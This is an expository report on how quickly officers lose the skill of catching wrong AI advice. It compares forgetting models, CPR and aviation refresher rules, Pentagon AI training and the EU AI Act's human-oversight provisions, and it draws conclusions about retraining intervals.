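| | Linear | Exponential | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after 1 month | 92% | 90% | 79% |
| Left after 3 months | 77% | 73% | 62% |
| Left after 6.5 months | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Left after 12 months | 8% | 28% | 41% |
| Time until 20% is lost | 2.6 months | 2.1 months | 0.9 months |

The same published figure therefore supports a refresher interval of one month or nearly three months, depending on the model of forgetting. For a stricter commander, who would accept a loss of only 10%, the interval would be 1.3 months, one month or 11 days.

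The power curve also depends on the unit chosen for t, because the 1 in its formula stands for one unit of time, here a month. If t is in weeks and the curve still passes through the same half-loss point, 20% is lost after two weeks. If t is in days, 20% is lost after four and a half days. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* gives the formula as (1 + μt)^−a, where μ sets the time scale and has to be estimated from data. There is no such estimate for override discrimination.

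Even the linear answer of 2.6 months depends on a simplification. The line Tatel fitted to the accuracy data starts at a loss of 0.25 standard deviations, which is already 17% of the average gain. As fitted, that line reaches 20% after about 0.6 months.

The commander also has to choose how much of the training gain officers can lose before a refresher, here 20%, and this is easier to judge in terms of missed errors. In the earlier example, freshly trained officers had a d′ of 2.12 and missed 20% of wrong advice. If untrained officers have a d′ of zero and the criterion stays the same, officers who lose a fifth of the gain would miss about 26% of wrong advice, and those who lose half would miss about 38%.

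### Which shape is most likely

Laboratory research favours the power curve for some kinds of memory. *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting* measured recognition in d′ after delays of up to 24 hours and found that a power curve fitted better than a linear or exponential one. But the power curve overestimated recognition after 30 minutes and underestimated it after a day. A day is also very short compared with the intervals a training planner has to consider.

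How well people learned the material may matter too. *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, a survey of retention studies, found that power curves fitted best when people had studied simple material once and were tested fairly soon. *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation* adds that forgetting tends to follow a straight line when material is better learned. If this applies to judging AI advice, officers who have had one short briefing need a refresher much sooner than officers who have practised thoroughly, even if both groups have the same half-loss time.

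Different curves can fit the same forgetting data almost equally well, so a good fit doesn't establish which curve is right. In the replication of Ebbinghaus, both a power curve and a sum of two exponentials explained more than 97% of the variation in each of four people's results. *Optimizing Human Learning* (2017) found that exponential and power curves did about equally well at predicting what users of the language app Duolingo would remember. A power curve's exponent can also change over time. *Retroactive interference model of forgetting* mentions a study in which it rose from about 0.1 to about 0.5. In the formula above, an exponent of 0.1 would put the 20% loss at more than eight months, and an exponent of 0.5 would put it at 17 days.

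There is some evidence of early skill loss over the months that matter to a unit. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, trained 38 novices to keep a simulated aircraft steady. The novices were significantly worse at their first retest, whether it came after two, three or six months, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Most of the loss seems to have happened in the first two months, although the researchers had expected skill to fade slowly at first and faster later.

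Wijlens and colleagues also hoped to find the best refresher interval, but couldn't. Five practice runs restored the skill after two months but not after three, which favours short, early refreshers. Yet at six months, people who had practised at three months did no better than people who had not practised at all. Each group had only 12 or 13 people, so a few unusual individuals could have caused this result.

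Sticha and Knerr (1984), in *Task-Element and Individual Differences in Procedural Learning and Retention*, describe a similar pattern among soldiers in an operational tank unit. The soldiers' performance did not depend on how long ago they had trained, apparently because most of the forgetting had happened before researchers first tested them, at least three months after training. Sticha and Knerr warn that comparing only two points in time is therefore misleading, because a skill looks very perishable if both tests are early and permanent if both are late.

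The German phishing study is closer to AI advice than any of these. Employees had 48% of their gain left after four months and 27% after eight. If each curve has to pass through the four-month result, the power curve predicts that 37% will be left at eight months, the exponential 23%, and the linear curve nothing. The exponential comes closest, though with such small groups this could be chance. According to these curves, employees had lost 20% of the gain after 0.6 months (power), 1.2 months (exponential) or 1.5 months (linear), all well under three months.

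### Adding up past practice

A curve that starts at the end of a course can't describe what happens after the first refresher. For that, a model has to combine several practice sessions. The best-known way of doing so comes from ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. Each memory has an activation A, which determines how easily it comes to mind:

A = ln Σ t^−d

Here t is the time since one past use of the memory, and d is the decay rate, usually 0.5. Σ adds up t^−d over every past use, and ln takes the natural logarithm of the total.

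Say an officer has applied the rule "find every control measure in the division's order" three times, 1, 9 and 25 days ago. With d at 0.5, the three terms are 1, 0.33 and 0.2. They add up to 1.53, so A is 0.43. If the officer doesn't use the rule for another 30 days, the terms shrink to 0.18, 0.16 and 0.13, and A falls to −0.75. A second formula turns activation into the chance of remembering:

chance of remembering = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ) / σ))

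where τ is a threshold and σ is the amount of random noise. If τ is −0.5 and σ is 0.5, the officer's chance of thinking of the rule drops from 86% to 38% in those 30 days.

The basic formula favours cramming, which is a serious flaw for planning refreshers. Two sessions on the same day a month ago contribute 0.37 to the total. If one of them had taken place a month earlier, they would contribute only 0.31, although experiments show that spacing sessions out usually helps. Pavlik and Anderson, in *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect*, solved this by letting the decay rate of each new use depend on how active the memory is at the time. Using a rule while it is still fresh leaves a trace that fades faster than if the rule had already started to fade. That would also explain why a refresher the day after a course achieves so little.

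### A separate schedule for each person

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has developed a model that builds in spacing and fits itself to each trainee. Gluck, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Performance in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, set out this Predictive Performance Equation, which is really a small set of equations:

activation = (N + a)^0.1 × age^−decay

decay = intercept + slope × average of 1 / log(gap)

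performance = 1 / (1 + e^((threshold − activation) / s))

N is the number of practice sessions so far, and a stands for experience from before the records began. The exponent of 0.1 gives practice steeply diminishing returns, so doubling the number of sessions raises activation by only 7%. The age is the average time since those sessions, weighted towards recent ones. Someone who practised 10 and 100 days ago has an age of 28 days, rather than the simple average of 55. In the second line, longer gaps between sessions lower the decay rate, which produces the spacing effect. In the third line, the constant s sets how sharply performance responds to activation.

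The software estimates a, the intercept, the slope and the threshold separately for each person. It can then predict when that person will fall below a required standard and schedule a refresher for that day.

*Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 475 nursing students. Each student had four initial sessions, then a year of refreshers every three months, every six months, or on dates chosen by the software. The researchers randomly assigned these schedules at the outset. The software scheduled refreshers to keep each student's score for chest compressions above the pass mark of 75 out of 100. Students who weren't yet reliably above it came back after a week. The others came back when the model predicted they would drop to 75, or after six months at the latest.

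A year later, the three-month and personalised groups performed equally well on compressions, and both were about a third of a standard deviation better than the six-month group. The personalised group's scores were less spread out, so fewer students scored far below the rest. Students in that group attended 3.28 refreshers on average, compared with four in the three-month group and two in the six-month group. About half of them needed only two, while 14% needed five or more.

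This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the equations were necessary. The first intervals the software chose were mostly close to either a week or six months, so it was largely separating students who needed help now from those who didn't. A simple rule based on the last score might have done the same, but the trial didn't include one. The personalised group's advantage over the six-month group may also come from its extra sessions. Only 225 students completed the year, mainly because others graduated. The manikins' manufacturer funded the study, and three of its five authors are named as inventors on patents for the software. Oermann and colleagues also found it fairly laborious to schedule everyone to the day.

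The model needs a lot of information about each person. Gluck and colleagues used it to predict how well 35 German students would perform resuscitation about a year later, and published their predictions before the final test. All the students had taken first-aid training to get their driving licences. The researchers knew roughly when, so they tried assuming that everyone had reached the pass mark then, but the predictions for the third session were more accurate without this assumption. Similarly, the date an officer finished an AI course may be of little use without the officer's scores.

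One score from the end of the course and one from a retest are too few to estimate the model's four unknowns for an officer. Gluck and colleagues filled this gap with typical values from an earlier resuscitation study, but these predicted the German students' first attempts poorly because the students started from a lower level. No earlier study provides such values for judging AI advice. *Parameter correlations in the predictive performance equation* describes how a model's estimates can depend on one another, so an instructor shouldn't read too much into one officer's estimated decay rate.

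### Which days at work count as practice

These models require a record of when a person practised. That is easy to keep for resuscitation, but an officer who uses an AI tool every day may be practising by checking its output, or may just be accepting it. Christoph Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory*, published in October 2026, is an attempt to predict whether people will check or accept, and what they will remember as a result.

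The theory covers people who judge whether evidence supports a claim, with an AI assistant's verdict to help them, and who then read a correct explanation from another source. It first describes how reliable they think the assistant is:

perceived reliability = (κ × ρ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ is the reliability they were told to expect, n is the number of verdicts they have seen, and m is how many of those turned out to be right. The number κ is how many verdicts' worth of experience the initial statement is worth to them. The second equation gives the chance that they check the evidence themselves:

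chance of checking = T + (1 − T) × h

T is 1 if people can't do the task without checking and 0 if they can copy the assistant's verdict. The function h falls as the assistant seems more reliable or checking takes more effort, and rises with people's confidence in their own judgment.

With parameters set to the middle of the ranges Trattner used in his simulations, someone who hears that the assistant is right 80% of the time starts by checking about 62% of its verdicts. After 24 correct verdicts in a row, the person believes it is right 92% of the time and checks only about 27%. A warning at the start of a course would wear off in the same way if officers then saw the tool get everything right.

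The theory models memory much as ACT-R does, with Pavlik and Anderson's change to the decay rate, but it gives each use a weight. Checking the evidence counts as 1, even if the person reaches the wrong answer, while reading the explanation without checking counts for much less (0 to 0.3 in the simulations). In the strict version of the theory, the person's reason for checking makes no difference.

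An assistant that is always right should therefore teach people less than one that sometimes errs, if they can copy its answers. The difference should vanish if the task forces them to check. Trattner simulated three weekly practice sessions followed by an unaided test 90 days later. The table shows the average share of claims that people checked and the median gain in accuracy over a baseline in which they could copy answers from an assistant that was always right and described as such.

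| Practice | Claims checked | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always-right assistant, copyable task | 16% | – |
| Assistant said to err but never does, copyable task | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Assistant that does err, copyable task | 57% | 3.6 points |
| Always-right assistant, task that requires checking | 100% | 5.8 points |

These predictions follow from the theory's assumptions, and nobody has tested the theory itself. Trattner chose the ranges himself, and the predicted gains shrink to almost nothing if people learn nearly as much from reading an explanation as from checking. He cites an experiment that offers some indirect support. School students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students without one, while students whose chatbot gave hints largely avoided this problem.

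It also leaves out the situation that matters most to a headquarters, where officers use a tool every day and nobody tells them about its errors. It is more useful for designing the refresher. Asking officers which line of the division's order contradicts the draft, rather than whether they accept the draft, would force them to check.

### Fixed dates or retraining after a failed test

Neither the curves nor the theory can give a reliable date for a refresher, so a unit could instead test its officers regularly and retrain only those who fail. Gugelmin-Almeida, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *A novel retraining strategy of chest compression skills for infant CPR*, tried this with 118 healthcare students. Right after a two-and-a-half-hour course, only 27% passed a two-minute test. Those who failed practised for a few minutes with feedback, and everyone came back a month later. Students who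 passed two monthly tests in a row had no more sessions until a final test six to ten months later.

Of the 87 students who stayed to the end, 78 reached this standard within four months, and 67 of those 78 passed the final test. That is a good result for so little practice, but the study had no comparison group on a fixed schedule, and requiring two passes a month apart selects people who remember well. Fixed dates don't guarantee competence either. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, a trial with 167 participants, 58% of those who trained monthly performed excellently, compared with 26% of those who trained every three months and 15% of those who trained once a year.

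Resuscitation is unusually easy to test because every compression provides a measurement and two minutes are enough. In a test of override discrimination, only cases with wrong advice can show whether an officer misses errors, and each of those cases yields one hit or one miss. The next table shows how many cases a test needs if it is to pass at least 90% of officers who still catch 80% of errors and no more than about 10% of officers whose skill has faded.

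| Errors the faded officer catches | Wrong-advice cases needed | Total cases if half are wrong | Total cases if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | 72 | 360 |
| 70% | About 130 | 260 | 1,300 |
| 73.5% (a fifth of the gain lost) | About 290 | 580 | 2,900 |

With 36 pieces of wrong advice, the pass mark would be 26. At one minute per case, the test would take over an hour if half the advice is wrong and six hours at a realistic 10%. It is not feasible to test an individual officer for the 20% loss that was supposed to trigger a refresher. Trattner's simulations show the same problem. On a test of 18 claims, people's scores varied with a standard deviation of 11 to 12 points, much more than most of the effects he was looking for.

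For this skill, finding out who needs a refresher can take longer than giving one to everyone. A refresher with 20 errors among 40 extracts is little more than half as long as the shortest test in the table. Instructors could save time by stopping each officer's test as soon as the result is clear, which would cut the average test to about 20 pieces of wrong advice. The test would then take about as long as the refresher, and officers would learn from it if they got the answers afterwards. But it would detect only officers who had lost about half of their gain.

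Fixed dates for everyone therefore make more sense here than they do for resuscitation, with extra practice for officers who do very badly in the refresher. Tests can still help a unit choose the dates, because it can pool its officers' results. If half the gain remains after 6.5 months, officers tested after 2.6 months should catch about 73.5% of errors under the linear curve and about 68% under the power curve. Telling the two curves apart would take roughly 450 pieces of wrong advice, or ten for each of 45 officers, and more if the officers differ a lot in skill.

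## The intervals that institutions set

Airlines and hospitals have long required refresher training at fixed intervals. Large organisations can sustain these schedules, but the intervals don't measure how long a skill lasts, because regulators also weigh cost, convenience and the harm a mistake could do. Rules for AI users are much newer, and most set no intervals.

### Airline pilots

In the United States, an airline can't assign a pilot to a flight crew unless the pilot has made three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft within the past 90 days. The rule, eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, allows pilots to do this in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more takeoffs and landings while a check pilot observes. These must include a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a landing from an instrument approach flown down to the lowest height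 the airline is authorised to use. The check pilot may require further manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

The European rule also requires three takeoffs and landings in 90 days (EUR-Lex, 2026). Airlines can extend the period to 120 days if the pilot flies with an instructor or examiner in the meantime.

Both rules count a particular action. Under the European rule, only landings made as the pilot flying count, so someone who spent three months in the cockpit while colleagues made every landing would not qualify. The equivalent for a staff officer would be to count the drafts the officer had checked against the source document, not the hours spent using the AI tool. But a count doesn't measure how well the action was done. Three clumsy landings satisfy the American rule, and only a pilot who has let the 90 days lapse has to demonstrate skill to an examiner.

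Other rules do require pilots to prove their skill. The table combines US, EU and British requirements. The British ones come from *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, a rule that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) took over from EU law.

| Requirement | Interval | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Three takeoffs and landings | 90 days | US, EU |
| Proficiency check | 6 months | Britain |
| Captain's proficiency check | 12 months, with another check or simulator training within the past 6 | US |
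| Line check, on an ordinary flight | 12 months | Britain |
| Emergency and safety equipment | 12 months | Britain |
| All major topics in crew teamwork | 3 years | Britain |
| All major system failures | 3 years | Britain |

LegalFix's *§ 121.441* gives the US intervals for captains. An older official edition, the Federal Aviation Administration's *§ 121.441 Proficiency checks* (2008), also gives them and includes the six-month option in full. The three-year cycle for system failures comes from British guidance, the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*. A pilot may therefore rehearse a particular failure only once in three years, despite being in a simulator much more often.

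None of these rules cites research for its interval. Pilots seem to keep their hand-eye skills longer than their memory for procedures, so the shortest interval in the table, the one for landings, protects the kind of skill that fades more slowly. That interval may still make sense, because a bad landing can kill everyone on board and every flight ends in a landing, while most system failures are rare.

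European rules for private pilots require more recent practice when more is at stake. A pilot with a light aircraft licence who flies alone needs 12 hours of flying and 12 takeoffs and landings in the past two years, including an hour of refresher training with an instructor, or else a proficiency check. To carry a passenger, the same pilot also needs three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. Landing skills don't fade faster when a pilot carries a passenger, so the shorter interval reflects the harm a mistake could do. Using that interval for AI users would assume that their mistakes are as serious as a pilot's.

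### Practice at catching errors

Part of pilots' training does resemble training in override discrimination. Airlines in Europe can replace much of their traditional checking with evidence-based training, which starts by assessing pilots and then focuses on what they did badly. The programme repeats some topics every six months, some every year and others every three years, according to slides by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2021). The slides list accidents, studies and surveys among EASA's evidence for the programme.

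One of its techniques, in-seat instruction, can involve an instructor sitting in a pilot's seat and making a deliberate mistake, so that the other pilot has to notice and intervene. In its explanation of the rules, EASA justifies the technique by citing substantial rates of undetected error, and argues that monitoring matters more as aircraft become more automated and reliable. It also states that "error management skills are subject to decay".

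Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring practice in catching planted errors. The situation only partly resembles AI advice, because the mistake comes from a colleague rather than a machine. A pilot in a simulator also expects something to go wrong, as an officer in a refresher would.

Aviation also has rules for when the equipment changes. A European light aircraft pilot who moves to another variant of the same class must first train on the differences or familiarise themselves with them, however recently they last trained. If the variant has a different type of engine and the pilot hasn't flown it for two years, the pilot needs further training or a check. A new version of an AI tool could also be a reason to retrain officers, even if they remember everything they learned about the old one.

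### Resuscitation certificates

Resuscitation is the best example of a skill for which researchers have tested the official retraining interval. The American Heart Association's certificates in basic life support last two years. Some hospitals have switched to the association's alternative, in which staff practise briefly on a manikin every three months.

The two trials described earlier support the change, because quarterly practice did better than six-monthly practice in one and better than yearly practice in the other. Neither trial tested a two-year gap, but people are unlikely to do better after two years without practice than after one.

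Monthly practice worked even better than quarterly practice, so three months is not necessarily the right interval for every purpose. A hospital that chooses quarterly practice is accepting less skill in exchange for fewer sessions.

A two-year certificate shows only that someone met the standard on the day of the course. A nurse's certificate may still be valid long after their chest compressions have become too shallow, and neither the nurse nor the hospital will know until the next test. An officer certified in AI use would have the same problem, but in that field nobody has yet run trials to show how long a certificate should last.

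### Why the yearly cycle is so common

A yearly refresher is convenient for an organisation's record-keeping, but it is less clear that it matches how quickly people forget. Each person has one expiry date, the cost falls in the same place in every budget, and a commander can report the share of people who are up to date. When someone changes post, the new unit can simply look up their date. Oermann and colleagues found that scheduling refreshers by individual performance is much more work.

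Rules often make the interval even more flexible so that checks are easier to schedule. Until October 2025, the British rule counted a pilot's six months from the end of the month of the check. If the pilot took the next check up to three months early, the new period still ran from the old expiry date. A pilot whose check expired on 31 July could therefore take the next one on 1 May and wait until 31 January for the one after, a gap of nine months even if the six-month rule was strictly enforced. This flexibility is sensible for an airline with hundreds of pilots and a few simulators.

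Some aviation intervals depend on a person's skill and require little extra administration. Under EU rules, pilots who meet the minimum standard in the language they use on the radio must retest after four years. Those one level higher must retest after six years, and those at the top level never need to. A unit could similarly give its weakest officers AI refreshers earlier, although a short test would misclassify many of those in the middle.

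Yearly training has a further drawback if everyone does it at once, because a unit that trains all its officers every January has no recently trained officers by December. Staggering the dates takes a little more work to organise but means that some officers will have trained recently at any time of year.

Completion rates are easy to track, but they can also hide whether a course works. The yearly security course at UC San Diego Health seems to have hardly changed how staff handled their email, but a completion rate of 100% would still have looked excellent in a report. Giving the course more often wouldn't have helped.

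### What the Pentagon requires of AI users

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and Grok. Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million. A little over a week after the launch, DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the reception was mixed and that some people who might never have used such models were being told to use them in their daily work.

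The available training mainly aims to get people to use the platform. Defense and Munitions reported that the free courses announced at the launch were meant to build confidence in using AI. When ChatGPT joined the platform, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, promised more training to help people learn the platform and fit AI into their daily work. An article from Joint Base San Antonio tells readers unfamiliar with AI where to find online training. A brief search of official sources found no rule requiring users to repeat this training after a set time or to prove that they can spot wrong output.

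Encouraging people to use AI can be reasonable, since the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled showed plenty of underreliance. The Marine Corps' AI lead told MeriTalk that adoption would depend less on the technology than on training and leadership. But confidence can rise without any improvement in judgment. A course that only made officers more willing to accept AI output would raise c and leave d′ unchanged, so they would let more errors through from the first day.

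The tool reminds users to double-check everything it provides, according to the San Antonio article. A built-in reminder has the advantage of needing no schedule. It might be enough for Baker but not for Adams, and people may stop noticing a message they see every day.

Adding more models also raises the problem that aviation handles with training on differences, since each model may make different mistakes.

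In section 1515 of the defense authorization act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave the Pentagon one year from 18 December 2025 to revise its mandatory cybersecurity training to include content on "the unique cybersecurity challenges posed by the use of artificial intelligence" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515 ("Incorporation of artificial intelligence considerations into cybersecurity training")*, 2025). An earlier list of provisions from the House Armed Services Committee referred to "Annual Cybersecurity Training", but the word "annual" doesn't appear in the final section, so the law sets a deadline for the revision and leaves the training's frequency to the Pentagon.

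The subject is also different. Someone could learn not to paste secret material into an AI tool, pass the course, and still accept a false travel time in a draft order. The law doesn't require a test of either kind of judgment.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems calls for training that helps operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions. It also calls for periodic review of that training, but sets no interval for retraining people who have already completed it. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI are more general. They call for appropriate judgment and care but set no training schedule.

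### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which exempts systems used only for military purposes, is the most detailed civilian law on human oversight of AI. It originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* weakened this requirement in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. Lawmakers said that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

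The law sets no standard course and requires no certificate, according to *AI literacy* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, but the regulator advises organisations to keep records of their training. It also recommends refreshers tailored to specific needs, for instance when an AI system or the way an organisation uses it changes. This advice addresses knowledge that goes out of date and sets no interval for retraining people who forget what they learned.

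Stricter rules cover the systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some recruitment tools, but they won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply such a system in a way that enables its human overseers to understand its limits, override its output and "remain aware" of automation bias. The word "remain" implies that awareness has to last, but the article doesn't specify how to maintain or check it. Being aware of the bias is also easier than resisting it. The students who followed an always-wrong chatbot rated it as unreliable and mostly followed it anyway.

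The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Competence demands more than awareness, and an overseer who could no longer recognise a wrong output would arguably not meet that standard. The article requires a system's logs to be kept for at least six months, but sets no interval for testing or retraining overseers.

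For remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces, the Act instead requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, border control and some other areas. Suppose Adams and Baker, who each miss 40% of wrong advice six months after their course, had to confirm every match. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 16% of wrong matches would get past both of them. At least one of them, usually Adams, would also reject about 22% of correct matches.

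In practice, the two checkers' mistakes would overlap, since a convincing false match is likely to fool both. They might also check less carefully if each expected the other to catch errors. Even so, a second check helps from the first day and doesn't depend on when either person last had a refresher.
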